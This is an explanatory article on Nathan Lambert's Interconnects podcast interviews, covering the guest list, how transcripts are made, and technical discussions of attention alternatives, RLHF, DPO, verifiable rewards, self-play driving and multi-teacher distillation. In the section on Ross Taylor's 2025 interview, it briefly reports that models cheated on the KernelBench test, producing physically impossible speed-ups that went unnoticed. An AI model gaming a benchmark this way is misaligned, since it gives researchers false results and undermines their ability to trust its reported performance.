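# The Interconnects interviews: Nathan Lambert's podcast conversations on post-training, open models and AI policy

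## How the interviews are made and who has appeared

Interconnects is a newsletter about artificial intelligence founded and run by Nathan Lambert, a researcher who trains language models. One to three times a week, it publishes essays, reviews of new models and surveys of openly released ones. Since December 2023 it has also included long conversations with researchers, model builders and policy writers, which Lambert publishes in a podcast feed alongside audio versions of his essays. When the twenty-first numbered conversation came out on 2 December 2026, the Danish podcast directory radio.dk listed 171 episodes in the feed, so about one episode in eight was a numbered conversation.

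Lambert describes his route to language models in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2*. He arrived at the University of California, Berkeley, in August 2017 to study microscopic mechanical devices, but soon decided he should work on AI. The well-known professors he asked to supervise him turned him down, and a post-doctoral researcher took him on. After his doctorate, he joined Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, in May 2022. ChatGPT appeared that November, and he wrote a viral explainer on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards answers that people prefer. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit in Seattle, hired him in October 2023, two months before the first interview.

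Four terms are central to his work there and to most of the interviews. A base model is a language model that has only been through pretraining, in which it learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a very large body of text. Post-training is all the training that follows, which turns the base model into an assistant, a reasoning model or an agent. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, traces the word to OpenAI, which brought it into public use with GPT-4 in 2023. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. A fully open model also comes with its training data and code. Ai2's Olmo models are the standard example. The programmer Simon Willison, in *4 posts tagged “nathan-lambert”*, points out that Ai2 releases their full training data, training process and intermediate checkpoints, which most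 makers of open-weight models do not release.

Lambert led post-training for Olmo and assembled the team behind Tülu 3, a 2024 project that post-trained Meta's Llama 3 base model and tried to beat Meta's own post-trained version. By the time he left Ai2 in 2026, he thought fully open post-training was about as far behind the leading companies as it had ever been. He now directs Trillium Labs, a non-profit that works on this problem. His goals on leaving included explaining clearly how frontier models are changing and maintaining a varied supply of open models, and his choice of guests reflects both.

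### Preparing and publishing an episode

Lambert (2023) introduced the first episode, *Interviewing Tri Dao and Michael Poli of Together AI*, by writing that "giving a voice to researchers" was the best way to cut through the noise around language models. He told his two guests that he wanted more scientists in a public discussion that the media had begun to dominate.

Preparation varies a good deal. The day before the first interview, Lambert published a long technical essay and left most of the mathematics there. In other cases, a guest has sent a list of claims to argue about. For a conversation in June 2026 with Finbarr Timbers, a colleague from Ai2, Lambert built a slide deck on the history of post-training. The two spent between 20 and 35 minutes of the 56-minute episode on the slides, so Interconnects' *Frontier post-training recipe review with Finbarr Timbers* recommends the video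 over the audio. Lambert opened his interview with Riley Goodside, a prompt engineer at Scale AI, by saying he wanted to understand why model builders, himself included, find it so hard to treat prompting as a science.

Each episode gets a page with timed chapters, links to the papers and models discussed, and a transcript. The audio goes to the usual podcast services, and most episodes also go to YouTube. Interconnects makes the transcripts with software, which has changed over the years. Lambert warned readers of the January 2025 episode on OLMo 2 that the AI-generated text often attributed lines to the wrong speaker. A year later, for the episode with the start-up Arcee AI, Interconnects used ElevenLabs' Scribe v2 and cleaned up the result with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool.

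The transcripts' worst errors are in technical terms. In the Timbers transcript, Tülu 3 appears as "two through three", and rejection sampling, a way of filtering a model's answers, appears as "projection sampling". The transcript of the first interview has "safe space space" where Dao was talking about state space models. Anyone quoting an episode should check the recording, or at least the paper the speaker had in mind.

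The format has loosened over time. "I don't really say I do interviews," Lambert told Timbers in June 2026, adding that people criticise him for interrupting his guests and that he was there to entertain. The episode's subtitle puts the word "Interview" in quotation marks. In December, Lambert (2026), in *Podcast #21*, announced that he and Florian Brand, who writes about open models for the newsletter, would record together monthly. Their episodes last about 50 minutes, while every numbered interview from December 2024 to February 2026 lasted 67 to 78 minutes. They also provide a different sort of evidence, because Brand and Lambert mostly react to other people's releases, whereas a guest who has built a model can report what happened during training.

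### The guests

The table covers the 21 numbered episodes and two without numbers.

| No. | Date | Guest | Affiliation at the time | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Dec 2023 | Tri Dao, Michael Poli | Together AI; Princeton (Dao, incoming), Stanford (Poli) | Alternatives to attention |
| 2 | Mar 2024 | Louis Castricato | Synth Labs, EleutherAI | RLHF and preference data |
| 3 | Jun 2024 | Dean W. Ball | Hyperdimensional newsletter | AI policy |
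| 4 | Aug 2024 | Sebastian Raschka | Lightning AI | Open models, Llama 3.1, teaching AI |
| 5 | Aug 2024 | Ross Taylor | Formerly Meta AI | Reasoning, Galactica, Llama fine-tuning |
| 6 | Sep 2024 | Riley Goodside | Scale AI | Prompting |
| 7 | Oct 2024 | Andrew Trask | OpenMined, Google DeepMind, Oxford | Privacy and access to data |
| 8 | Oct 2024 | Arvind Narayanan | Princeton | AI hype |
| 9 | Oct 2024 | Andrew Carr | Cartwheel | Generative AI in creative work |
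| 10 | Nov 2024 | Tim Dettmers | Ai2, Carnegie Mellon | Open-source AI, agents, model compression |
| 11 | Dec 2024 | Finbarr Timbers | Independent writer, formerly DeepMind | Reinforcement learning |
| 12 | Jan 2025 | OLMo 2 leads | Ai2 | Pretraining a fully open model |
| 13 | Mar 2025 | Eugene Vinitsky | New York University | Self-play for self-driving cars |
| 14 | Jul 2025 | Ross Taylor | General Reasoning | Chinese open models, scaling reasoning |
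| 15 | Nov 2025 | Ant Group's model team | Ant Group | A Chinese company's open models |
| 16 | Jan 2026 | Arcee AI's team | Arcee AI | Building the Trinity Large model |
| 17 | Feb 2026 | Bryan Catanzaro | Nvidia | The Nemotron open models |
| – | Mar 2026 | Dean W. Ball | Hyperdimensional newsletter | Open models and government control |
| 18 | Jun 2026 | Finbarr Timbers | Ai2 (last day) | Post-training recipes |
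| – | Jul 2026 | Florian Brand | Interconnects | Open models after Kimi K3 |
| 19 | Sep 2026 | JS Denain | Epoch AI | AI that speeds up AI research, the US–China gap |
| 20 | Oct 2026 | Florian Brand | Interconnects | Kimi K3.1 Pro, cybersecurity |
| 21 | Dec 2026 | Florian Brand | Interconnects | Amazon's Ergo model, forecasts for 2027 |

*Interviews*, the Interconnects newsletter's index, gives the interview numbers from 11 onwards. The uncertain earlier numbers can be worked out from publication order. On its older podcast site, Interconnects introduced the Ball episode as the return of the series after a break, and Raschka, Taylor and Goodside followed, so Ball is number 3 and Raschka is number 4. Dettmers is number 10 because he appeared in the five weeks between Carr and Timbers, where that number belongs.

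Taylor returned as a guest in July 2025, Ball in March 2026 and Timbers in June 2026. Lambert wondered aloud that June whether Timbers was the first to return, but said he hadn't checked.

The 23 episodes have 18 guests, counting each team, including Dao and Poli, as one. At their first appearance, seven had built open models or tools for making them: Dao and Poli, Castricato, Taylor, the OLMo 2 leads, Ant Group, Arcee AI and Catanzaro. Dettmers, Narayanan and Vinitsky count as academics. Raschka, Timbers, Brand and Denain came mainly as technical writers or analysts, and Ball is the only policy writer. Goodside and Carr worked at companies selling data or creative tools. Trask held a post at Google DeepMind but came to talk about OpenMined, a non-profit that helps researchers use data they cannot see directly. Some guests could be grouped differently (Dao was about to become a professor),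 but under any reasonable grouping, nobody has come on to speak for a closed lab.

No one from OpenAI or Anthropic has appeared, apart from former staff such as Carr. Nor has anyone from DeepSeek, Moonshot or Alibaba's Qwen team, the Chinese developers whose models come up often, or any serving government official. In his farewell post, Lambert describes senior scientists moving into closed companies and leaving a vacuum that people like him filled, which may explain the absence of OpenAI and Anthropic. Guests who explain how the leading American labs train their models are therefore relying on published papers, experience from past jobs or guesswork.

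Some guests have professional ties to Lambert. He worked at Ai2 with the OLMo 2 leads, with Dettmers and, by the time of Timbers's second visit, with Timbers. In Interconnects' *Breaking down the latest AI news with real-world frontier model experience*, Lambert discloses that he has been a paid adviser to Arcee AI since June 2026, five months after that company's episode.

Carr's interview is the furthest from the podcast's usual subjects. Carr co-founded Cartwheel, which makes models that animate characters for games and film from written descriptions, and had previously worked on Codex, OpenAI's early programming model. According to the notes in My Podcast Data's *Explore every episode of the podcast Interconnects*, Carr and Lambert discussed how Cartwheel's models differ from those that control robots, how much supervision creative work needs, and what makes a research culture succeed.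 They also talked about Meta's smart glasses and Claude's new ability to operate a computer, which Lambert had covered in an essay the week before.

### The first interview: Dao and Poli on life after attention

The central prediction of the December 2023 interview has since had a fair test. The interview was still Lambert's most-viewed on YouTube in March 2026.

It started with the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, and attention, the operation at the transformer's core. Attention compares each token with itself and every token before it, so a text of L tokens needs 1 + 2 + … + L = L(L + 1)/2 comparisons. That is about 500,000 for 1,000 tokens and about 50 million for 10,000, so a text ten times as long needs about a hundred times as many comparisons. The model also has to store a record of every earlier token while it writes, so memory use grows with the length of the text.

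Dao said people put up with this because attention is general enough to learn almost anything from data and suits graphics chips, which can process all the tokens of a training text at once. Older recurrent neural networks process one token at a time and update an internal state. Dao compared them to a person who finishes a document and answers questions about it from memory. The state has a fixed size, so each update takes the same amount of computation, and the total grows in proportion to the number of tokens.

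A recurrent model has to fit everything worth remembering into its state. Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, describe the choice between designs as one about compression. Attention doesn't compress the text at all, which makes it effective but computationally demanding. A recurrent model needs less computation, but its performance depends on how well its state summarizes the text.

Mamba, which Dao built with Albert Gu of Carnegie Mellon University, was an attempt at a better summary. It belongs to a family called state space models, whose basic rule is

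hₜ = A·hₜ₋₁ + B·xₜ  and  yₜ = C·hₜ

where x is the incoming token, h the state and y the output. In earlier models of this family A, B and C stayed the same for every token, so the model had no way to keep a name and drop the filler around it. Gu and Dao illustrate the failure with a copying task that scatters the tokens to remember at random among irrelevant ones. Mamba calculates B, C and the size of each update step from the token it is reading, and so can decide what to let in.

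That change meant Mamba could no longer use a convolution, a mathematical shortcut that processes the whole sequence in parallel but requires fixed matrices. Dao's replacement keeps the large state in a small, fast memory on the graphics chip, which avoids slow transfers to main memory.

The largest Mamba model had about 3 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens. Gu and Dao report that it matched transformers twice its size and generated text five times as fast as transformers of similar size. In the interview, Dao called the models a proof of concept and an academic comparison, and said nobody should expect them to do useful work. Interconnects' companion essay, *State-space LLMs* (2023), adds that the comparison somewhat favored Mamba, because the Pythia transformers it beat were no longer the most efficient for their size.

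Poli had worked on StripedHyena, a 7-billion-parameter model that mixes attention with convolution-based layers. Lambert compared it with Mistral 7B, a popular open-weight model, and slightly preferred Mistral's answers. Poli claimed more broadly that combining different kinds of layers, including full attention, works better than using any one kind alone for the same amount of computation. Neither guest expected attention to disappear, and Dao thought people might still use the word "transformer" for models with other layers mixed in.

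Lambert later wrote in Interconnects' *Olmo Hybrid and future LLM architectures* that the early models fizzled out, partly because they were awkward to train and faltered at larger sizes. By March 2026, however, Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, Moonshot's Kimi Linear, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Nano and IBM's Granite 4 were all hybrids. Their adoption supports Poli's position, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the architecture, since those models also differ in data and training.

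Ai2 supplied the better test. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, took the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 and replaced three quarters of its attention layers with a recurrent layer called Gated DeltaNet, keeping the rest of the training as close as they could. Lambert is one of the paper's many authors. The hybrid reached the same score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, with 49% fewer training tokens. The memory saving is large as well: for a text of 32,000 tokens a full attention layer stores 512 MiB and a Gated DeltaNet layer about 1 MiB. (The layers it replaced looked back over only 4,096 tokens, so the real saving was much smaller.)

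One headline result was the hybrid's 14.1-point lead over Olmo 3 at 64,000 tokens on RULER, a test of long documents, but the hybrid also used a newer method of adapting to long texts. When both models used the same method, the lead was 6 points. At 4,000 tokens, Olmo 3 scored higher.

Poli was right about hybrids that use Gated DeltaNet, but not about those that use Mamba-2, the successor to Dao's own model. In Ai2's scaling experiments, the Gated DeltaNet hybrid beat a purely recurrent model, which in turn beat the plain transformer, and the gaps held as the models grew. Merrill and colleagues also prove that the hybrid can solve certain problems, related to running code, that neither component can express alone. A hybrid of Mamba-2 and attention did better than pure Mamba-2 but worse than the plain transformer.

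The advantage also shrank after pretraining. When Ai2 put the hybrid through the post-training it had designed for Olmo 3, the model gained on knowledge and lost on extended reasoning. Lambert's best guess was that a different architecture needs different example answers to learn from. The software for running hybrids was also immature, and the settings that kept the model numerically stable slowed it so much that reinforcement learning took more computing than it did for the ordinary 7-billion-parameter transformer. He expected the tools to need another three to six months. He put the chance that at least one of the three leading closed model families already used a recurrent design at about 50%, but called that a total guess.

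## What guests said about post-training and reinforcement learning

### Preference data and the move from PPO to DPO

When Louis Castricato came on in March 2024, the standard picture of post-training still had three steps, which OpenAI had set out two years earlier for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model learns to imitate example answers. People then compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict their choices. If it gives answers A and B the scores r(A) and r(B), its predicted chance that a person prefers A is

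P(A over B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. In the third step, the model writes new answers and the reward model scores them. A reinforcement learning algorithm, usually proximal policy optimization (PPO), then makes the high-scoring answers more likely.

Louis Castricato helped found Carper AI, which built an early open library for RLHF, and Lambert said much of the information in his own first explainer came from Castricato. In Interconnects' *Interviewing Louis Castricato of Synth Labs and Eleuther AI on RLHF*, Castricato described removing a random 10% of a preference dataset, training a model on the rest, and repeating this with a different 10% each time. The models behaved differently, but he found the differences very hard to measure and had almost no way to tell which missing examples had caused them.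 He gave no figures and didn't mention retraining on identical data as a control, so some of the variation may have been ordinary training noise.

The experiment was relevant that week because Google's Gemini had been forcing diversity into pictures of historical scenes, and Lambert wanted to know how such behaviour gets into a model. He estimated that open projects used 50,000 to 100,000 training examples for RLHF and that Meta's Llama 2 used about 1.5 million, and he guessed 10 million for closed models. A tenth of Llama 2's data would be 150,000 examples, far too many to check by hand for the cause of one odd behaviour.

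PPO was also hard to run. Carper typically needed about 100 GPUs to apply it to models of 70 to 100 billion parameters, and the training software had to keep sending updated weights to the software that generated answers. Castricato's "secret" was early stopping, which meant launching 300 runs and killing all but the three that looked healthy after a few updates.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids most of this because it needs no separate reward model and generates no text during training. For a preferred answer A and a rejected answer B, it minimizes

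loss = −log σ(β[log(π(A)/π₀(A)) − log(π(B)/π₀(B))])

where π is the probability the model gives an answer, π₀ is the probability from a frozen copy made before training, and β sets how strongly training holds the model to that copy. The loss falls as the model shifts probability from B to A. Developers can calculate the copy's probabilities in advance, and Castricato said the cost is then about the same as for ordinary fine-tuning, which people do on gaming cards.

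He thought the field had changed algorithms without changing its data. A PPO dataset is used to train a reward model that has to judge all sorts of answers, whereas a DPO dataset is used to train the language model directly on which of two answers is better. He proposed creating pairs by making a good answer worse or a bad one better. Ai2 later did something similar for Olmo 3, pairing answers from larger and smaller models of the same family.

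Ross Taylor, who had worked on reasoning and Llama at Meta, warned against treating DPO's popularity as proof of its quality. That August, in *Interviewing Ross Taylor on LLM reasoning, Llama fine-tuning, Galactica, agents*, he told Lambert that companies usually pick a method for practical reasons. PPO on a 405-billion-parameter model, for example, also requires keeping a reward model and a value model (which predicts future reward) in memory.

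By June 2026, according to Finbarr Timbers, DPO had disappeared from nearly all the leading recipes, though Olmo 3 kept it. Lambert hypothesized that Olmo 3 had learned from answers written by Qwen and DeepSeek models, which read quite unlike its own, and that DPO reduced the problems this caused. A lab that generates its examples with its own models would have fewer of these problems. Timbers suspected that DPO had also disappeared partly because of fashion, since Nvidia had kept an old-fashioned RLHF stage for Nemotron 3 Super and reported large gains from it.

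### Rewards for reasoning, before and after o1

Taylor's first interview came out a month before OpenAI released o1, the model that made long written reasoning the industry's main topic. He argued that predicting the next token is the wrong objective for mathematics, where one wrong token can ruin a solution, and that models should instead be trained to get the final answer right.

His evidence came from Galactica, the science model his team had released at Meta in 2022. It solved about 48% of the school problems in a test called GSM8K on its first attempt, but for 98% of them at least one of 100 attempts was right. Taylor concluded that the model already knew how to answer and was merely unreliable, so the work lay in rewarding the good attempts. (A hundred attempts also leave more room for luck.)

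Lambert asked about process reward models, which score each step of a solution, and complained that the training data was hard to create. Taylor's team had been deriving step scores from final answers instead. For example, a model could write two steps of a solution, then finish the problem eight times from there. If it gets six right, the solution so far scores 0.75. If only two of eight attempts succeed after a third step, the score drops to 0.25, which suggests that the third step was probably a mistake without anyone having to label it.

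Step-by-step rewards of this kind did not become standard in labs' published recipes. Taylor himself, back on the podcast in July 2025, described o1 as "essentially RL from verifiable reward", with a very good base model and enough experiments to find settings that worked. He was interpreting a closed model from outside, but DeepSeek's published recipe for R1 also relies on checking final answers, and none of the recipes Lambert summarized in June 2026 includes a process reward model. Taylor still expected something similar to matter for agents, whose work can run for hours and whose reward model would have to assess whether they are getting closer to their goal.

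Lambert's September 2024 interview with Riley Goodside approached reasoning through prompting. Lambert introduced it with a line from an Anthropic podcast: "now we write essays and treat them as code." Interconnects' *Interviewing Riley Goodside on the science of prompting* lists o1, chain of thought, evaluation and the future of prompting as its subjects. Chain of thought, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, spread as a prompting technique, and labs then used post-training to make models do it unasked. Taylor's team had already taught Galactica to put its working between special markers.

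Post-training also changes which prompts work. Lambert recalled that Galactica would not write a poem about a sad goldfish when asked, but did it well when the request looked like a document heading. Castricato said that when he was at Stability AI, putting a sentence about being "trained by OpenAI" before the test questions raised a model's scores.

When Timbers first appeared that December, Lambert said that a year earlier they would have spent the hour on PPO versus DPO. Since o1, people were optimistic about reinforcement learning again, and Timbers agreed that "we're so back". *Interviewing Finbarr Timbers on the "We are So Back" Era* was meant to explain the field from its origins, through the Atari and board-game systems of the 2010s, to ChatGPT. Timbers started with the textbook definition, a Markov decision process. An agent sees a state, takes an action, receives a reward and moves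 to a new state, and it tries to collect as much reward as it can. For a language model, the state is the text so far and the action is the next token.

In November 2024, Ai2's Tülu 3 team coined the term "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" (RLVR) for the method that would dominate the following year. In RLVR, a program replaces the reward model and checks whether the answer is right, for instance by comparing a number with the known solution or running code against tests. DeepSeek published R1, which relied centrally on RLVR, in January 2025, so the optimism of December looked justified within weeks.

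DeepSeek's algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), drops PPO's value model. It samples a group of answers to the same question, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward, and divides by the standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. Each right answer then scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, and every token in an answer gets that answer's score. If all eight are right, or all wrong, every score is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

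### Vinitsky on self-play for driving

Lambert invited Eugene Vinitsky, a New York University professor and friend from graduate school, partly to clear up confusion about self-play, which Vinitsky defines as training in which an agent plays copies of itself. Press reports about an OpenAI project had described a model that seemed to talk to itself. Readers mistook this for self-play, and Lambert said the mistake misled people for a year. Self-play produced superhuman players of Go, where a best strategy exists even if nobody has found it, and training can move towards it.

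In Interconnects' *Interviewing Eugene Vinitsky on self-play for self-driving*, Vinitsky imagined simulated cars agreeing on an indicator code in which left, left, right, right means "turning left at 25 miles an hour". The code would work perfectly among those cars but fail once a human who didn't know it joined the road.

Vinitsky had worked on the problem at Apple for a year and a half, in a team of about eight. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes the result. Their simulator, Gigaflow, runs 38,400 small worlds at once, each with up to 150 road users, on distorted versions of eight maps. One network with six million parameters controls every car, lorry, cyclist and pedestrian. The main reward is for reaching a destination without a collision, with smaller terms for things like keeping to the lane and stopping at red lights.

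The researchers randomized the weights on those terms, so some drivers are careful, others run lights, and a few drive into oncoming traffic. No driver can see another's weights or destination. Vinitsky says sensible driving emerges because each copy has to be ready for anything the others might do. Crashes also help, because crashed cars stop where they are and the others learn early in training to steer around them.

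A full run covers 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving, in under ten days on a single machine with eight graphics chips. At the stated cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, that comes to under $8,000. Training uses PPO and a filter that discards up to 80% of the experience, because the network learns little from uneventful driving.

Trained without human driving data, the network beat specialized systems on three public benchmarks. In one, based on recorded Waymo traffic, it had 187 collisions in 44,097 scenarios, and Cusumano-Towner and colleagues judged only five of them both avoidable and the network's fault. In long simulations it averaged 3 million kilometres between incidents. Vinitsky put human drivers at one crash every 20,000 to 100,000 miles, but the two figures aren't comparable. The system handled prediction, planning and control, while the simulator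 supplied the positions of everything around it. Vinitsky stressed that simulation is a limited way to measure human-level driving.

Later research has supported the method but narrowed the claim that it needs no human data. *SPACeR* (2025) says a main obstacle to using self-play on real roads is that it diverges from human behaviour. Vinitsky's own group came to agree. In *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026), Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues write that pure self-play can teach "effective but alien driving conventions". Their solution uses 30 minutes of human demonstrations, 2,500 times less than comparable imitation methods, and trains in 15 hours on one consumer graphics card.

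*DriveZero* (2026) compares self-play with training one car at a time in the same simulator. Four self-play variants averaged between 92.2 and 93.1 points across six evaluations, about the same as the single-car version, although they had twice as many training updates. The scenes had at most ten other cars driven by the network being trained, so the result is weak evidence about self-play at Gigaflow's scale. In *Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the self-driving truck company PlusAI presents self-play as a way to prepare for rare combinations of hazards.

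Vinitsky's lesson for language models was that reinforcement learning had improved mainly with the number of samples, while larger networks brought uncertain gains and needed more compute for each sample. Vinitsky told Interconnects that developers would just have to "bite the bullet" and generate a great many attempts at problems where a program can check the answer. Lambert said Ai2 was seeing the same thing, with fast progress at first and then a long period in which scores kept rising slowly.

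### Taylor on reasoning research and its tests

Few academic groups can afford that many attempts. In *Interviewing Ross Taylor on the state of AI*, from July 2025, Taylor said most open reasoning research since R1 had been unhelpful because papers added some clever structure to the training algorithm but tested it on a small base model for relatively few steps, which can't show whether it still helps in a large run. He also said reinforcement learning was often the wrong tool for small models, citing a Qwen paper in which it took 17 times as much computing as distillation, which trains one model to match the outputs of another.

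He made exceptions for simple changes, such as not penalizing a model when its answer runs past the length limit. He also liked the Qwen team's new GSPO algorithm. During training, a model makes several updates from one batch of answers, so by the later updates it differs slightly from the model that wrote them. GRPO corrects for this token by token, which adds noise, while GSPO makes one correction for the whole answer. Lambert doubted GSPO would matter much. DeepSeek still used GRPO for V3.2 that December.

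Taylor's other complaint was about the tests. Many papers reported gains on AIME, an American mathematics competition with two 15-question papers a year. With 30 questions, one question is worth 3.3 points. For a model that gets half of them right, the standard error is

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 30) ≈ 0.091

or about 9 points. Two equally good models tested on separate sets of 30 could easily score 10 points apart. Researchers can reduce the noise by giving both models the same questions and averaging over repeated attempts, but they are still relying on 30 problems to stand for all of mathematics. A standard error of one point would take 2,500.

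Lambert had seen a worse problem at first hand as co-author of a paper in which Qwen models scored higher after training on random rewards. The algorithm had pushed the models further towards whatever they already did most often. If a model uses a certain approach two thirds of the time and that approach works well on the test, its score rises even though the rewards contain no information. Any new method tested only on Qwen could look good for the same reason.

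Taylor thought researchers should stop building puzzles and games and ask which new abilities they wanted. For tasks without a single right answer, he favoured rubrics. A rubric is a checklist written for one question, which a language model uses to grade the response. The checklist for a survey of reinforcement learning might include comparing methods and covering PPO. The score rises gradually as the answer improves, which gives the model being trained more to learn from than pass or fail. Taylor had heard that OpenAI trained its Deep Research product on only 1,000 to 2,000 good rubrics, though he called this a rumour.

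He expected hand-written rubrics to fade as models improved, but saw a shortage of good evaluations as an obstacle for anyone building agents. People were publishing speed-ups on KernelBench, a test of code for graphics chips, that were physically impossible on the hardware. The models had found ways to cheat, and nobody had looked closely. He also thought the shortage gave small groups unusual influence, since writing a good test takes far less computing than training a model. He asked Lambert what the main benchmark would be in a year, and Lambert was sure it would involve agents. Several of the 2026 recipes have separate training stages for agents, which partly supports Lambert's prediction.

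### Timbers on recipes with many teachers

Timbers's second visit, in June 2026, was about those recipes. The table is based on the summary Interconnects published with the episode. "RL" stands for reinforcement learning, and a specialist is a copy of the model trained for one field, such as coding.

| Model | Date | Main stages |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT (OpenAI) | Mar 2022 | SFT, reward model, PPO |
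| Tülu 3 (Ai2) | Nov 2024 | SFT, DPO, RLVR |
| DeepSeek R1 | Jan 2025 | Short SFT, reasoning RL, SFT on filtered answers, final RL |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | Dec 2025 | Six specialists, SFT on their answers, one mixed RL run |
| MiMo Flash V2 (Xiaomi) | Jan 2026 | SFT, about six specialists, MOPD |
| GLM-5 (Z.ai) | Feb 2026 | SFT, then RL for reasoning, agents and general use |
| DeepSeek V4 | Apr 2026 | More than ten specialists, MOPD |
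| Nemotron 3 Ultra (Nvidia) | Jun 2026 | SFT, two rounds of MOPD with more than ten specialists |
| MAI-Thinking-1 (Microsoft) | Jun 2026 | Three specialists, SFT on their answers, final RL |

Labs turned to multi-teacher on-policy distillation (MOPD) because reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and agent tasks in a single run eventually improves one at the expense of another. With MOPD, separate teams can train specialist models in parallel, which suits a large organization better than a small one like Ai2. Timbers distinguished this use of distillation from copying the leading closed models.

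The method works as follows:

1. The lab trains a specialist teacher for each field, usually with SFT and then reinforcement learning.
2. The general model, or student, writes its own answer to a question.
3. The system sends that answer to the teacher for the question's field, which calculates how likely it would have been to choose each possible token at every point.
4. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

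"On-policy" refers to the second step. Because the student learns from text it wrote itself, the teacher can correct it in the situations its own mistakes lead to. The quantity that training reduces is the reverse Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, added up over the tokens of the answer:

KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ p_student · ln(p_student / p_teacher)

Suppose only two tokens are possible. The student gives each a probability of 0.5, and the teacher gives them 0.9 and 0.1. The divergence is 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) = −0.29 + 0.80, or about 0.51 nats (the unit for natural logarithms). If the student moves to 0.8 and 0.2, the divergence falls to 0.04. Most of the original divergence comes from the second token, which had a much higher probability under the student than under the teacher.

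RLVR scores an answer as a whole, while MOPD gives a correction at every token. In that sense, MOPD provides the detailed feedback Taylor wanted in 2024, though it comes from teacher models rather than from a model that scores steps. Timbers said the change is small for a lab that already has reinforcement learning software, since most of the software stays the same.

To see how much of a teacher's skill gets through, Lambert and Timbers turned to a table in Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra paper, which reports a recovery rate:

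recovery = (final student − starting student) / (teacher − starting student)

A student that starts at 60 and ends at 75, with a teacher at 80, has recovered 75% of the possible gain. The ratio becomes erratic when the teacher is barely better than the starting student, so it should be read alongside the scores. Lambert couldn't work out at first which checkpoint counted as the start, and Timbers concluded that it was the student after a general round of RLVR. On most benchmarks he saw a significant gap between student and teacher, which surprised him because he remembered a claim in a DeepSeek paper that a final general stage recovers the specialists' performance.

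Lambert also read out Nvidia's warning that teachers from "substantially different training pipelines" merge badly. Nvidia hypothesizes that a teacher and student trained on different SFT data learn to reason in different styles. The student's answers would then be unfamiliar to the teacher, making the teacher's corrections less reliable. Nvidia had run into this because it developed the teachers and student at the same time. Timbers recalled a paper with a possible remedy, in which the student learns first from a partly trained teacher, say after 250 of 1,000 steps, and then from later versions, so that the two never differ too much. Lambert wanted Nvidia to release its teachers so that outsiders could study the problem.

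It isn't clear that a leading lab needs MOPD. Z.ai and Microsoft don't report using it, nor does Moonshot for Kimi K2.5, which went from SFT to joint training on text and images. Timbers admired Microsoft's "conservative recipe", having seen more ambitious ones fail because they were too complex, and said he didn't know how much better MOPD was than running SFT on the specialists' answers. Lambert cautioned that the recipes might be more alike than they look in the papers. The papers can also conflict on basic settings. Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 both vary the randomness of the model's sampling during training, but as Timbers remembered it, one team insists on starting high and the other on starting low.

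When he interviewed Timbers, Lambert was finishing a book on RLHF and post-training and preparing a video course, and he told Timbers that their conversation belonged at the advanced end of the course. He had told Taylor in 2025 that, until he began writing the book, he hadn't worked through the mathematical details of these algorithms for several years.

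## What guests said about building open models

A lab needs a base model before it can post-train anything, and in 2024 labs outside the largest companies usually chose Meta's Llama. Sebastian Raschka's episode that August covered Llama 3.1, and Tim Dettmers's in November covered compression, which shrinks a finished model so it can run on modest hardware. Ross Taylor said in July 2025 that Llama 3 had still been a fairly established standard when he first appeared on the podcast a year earlier, and that the pace of releases since then had been "absolutely relentless".

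Four episodes between January 2025 and February 2026 are with teams that pretrained models of their own.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute or cost | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B (Ai2) | 7 billion | About 5 trillion | About 200,000 H100 hours | Weights, data and code all public |
| Ling 2.0 1T (Ant Group) | 1 trillion, 50 billion active | Not given | Not given | Open weights (MIT licence for its successor) |
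| Trinity Large (Arcee AI) | 400 billion, 13 billion active | 17 trillion | About 2,000 B300 chips; $20 million for four models | Apache 2.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano (Nvidia) | 31.6 billion, 3.2 billion active | 25 trillion | Not given | Nvidia Open Model License |

The H100 and B300 are Nvidia chips, and the MIT and Apache 2.0 licences allow commercial use with few conditions. All the models except OLMo 2 are mixtures of experts. A model of this kind contains many small networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. Its total size determines how much memory it needs, and its active size determines how much computing each token takes. A common rule of thumb for training is

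operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

which gives about 1.3 × 10²⁴ for Trinity Large, roughly six times the figure for OLMo 2 7B. A dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) with 400 billion parameters would have needed about 30 times as much computing as Trinity Large for the same data.

### How training runs go wrong

Ai2 started OLMo on donated computing time. In autumn 2022 it asked the chipmaker AMD to support a plan to train BLOOM, an existing open model, on another 300 billion tokens. AMD replied only after ChatGPT came out, by which time the plan looked dated. The following February, 40 or 50 Ai2 researchers met for half a day to plan a new model, which they at first built alongside other work. AMD provided 2 million GPU hours on LUMI, a Finnish supercomputer that was still coming online, so the team often couldn't tell whether problems came from its own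 code or the machine. The first complete 7-billion-parameter run took 35 days, but by January 2025 Ai2 could repeat it in three.

A 70-billion-parameter training run in early 2024 stalled after about 1.3 trillion tokens. Dirk Groeneveld, who led pretraining, told Lambert about two warning signs: spikes in the training measurements became more frequent, and the gradient norm, which reflects how strongly each batch of data pushes the model to change, rose slowly. Whenever the norm reached 0.4, the run failed, regardless of what the team had adjusted.

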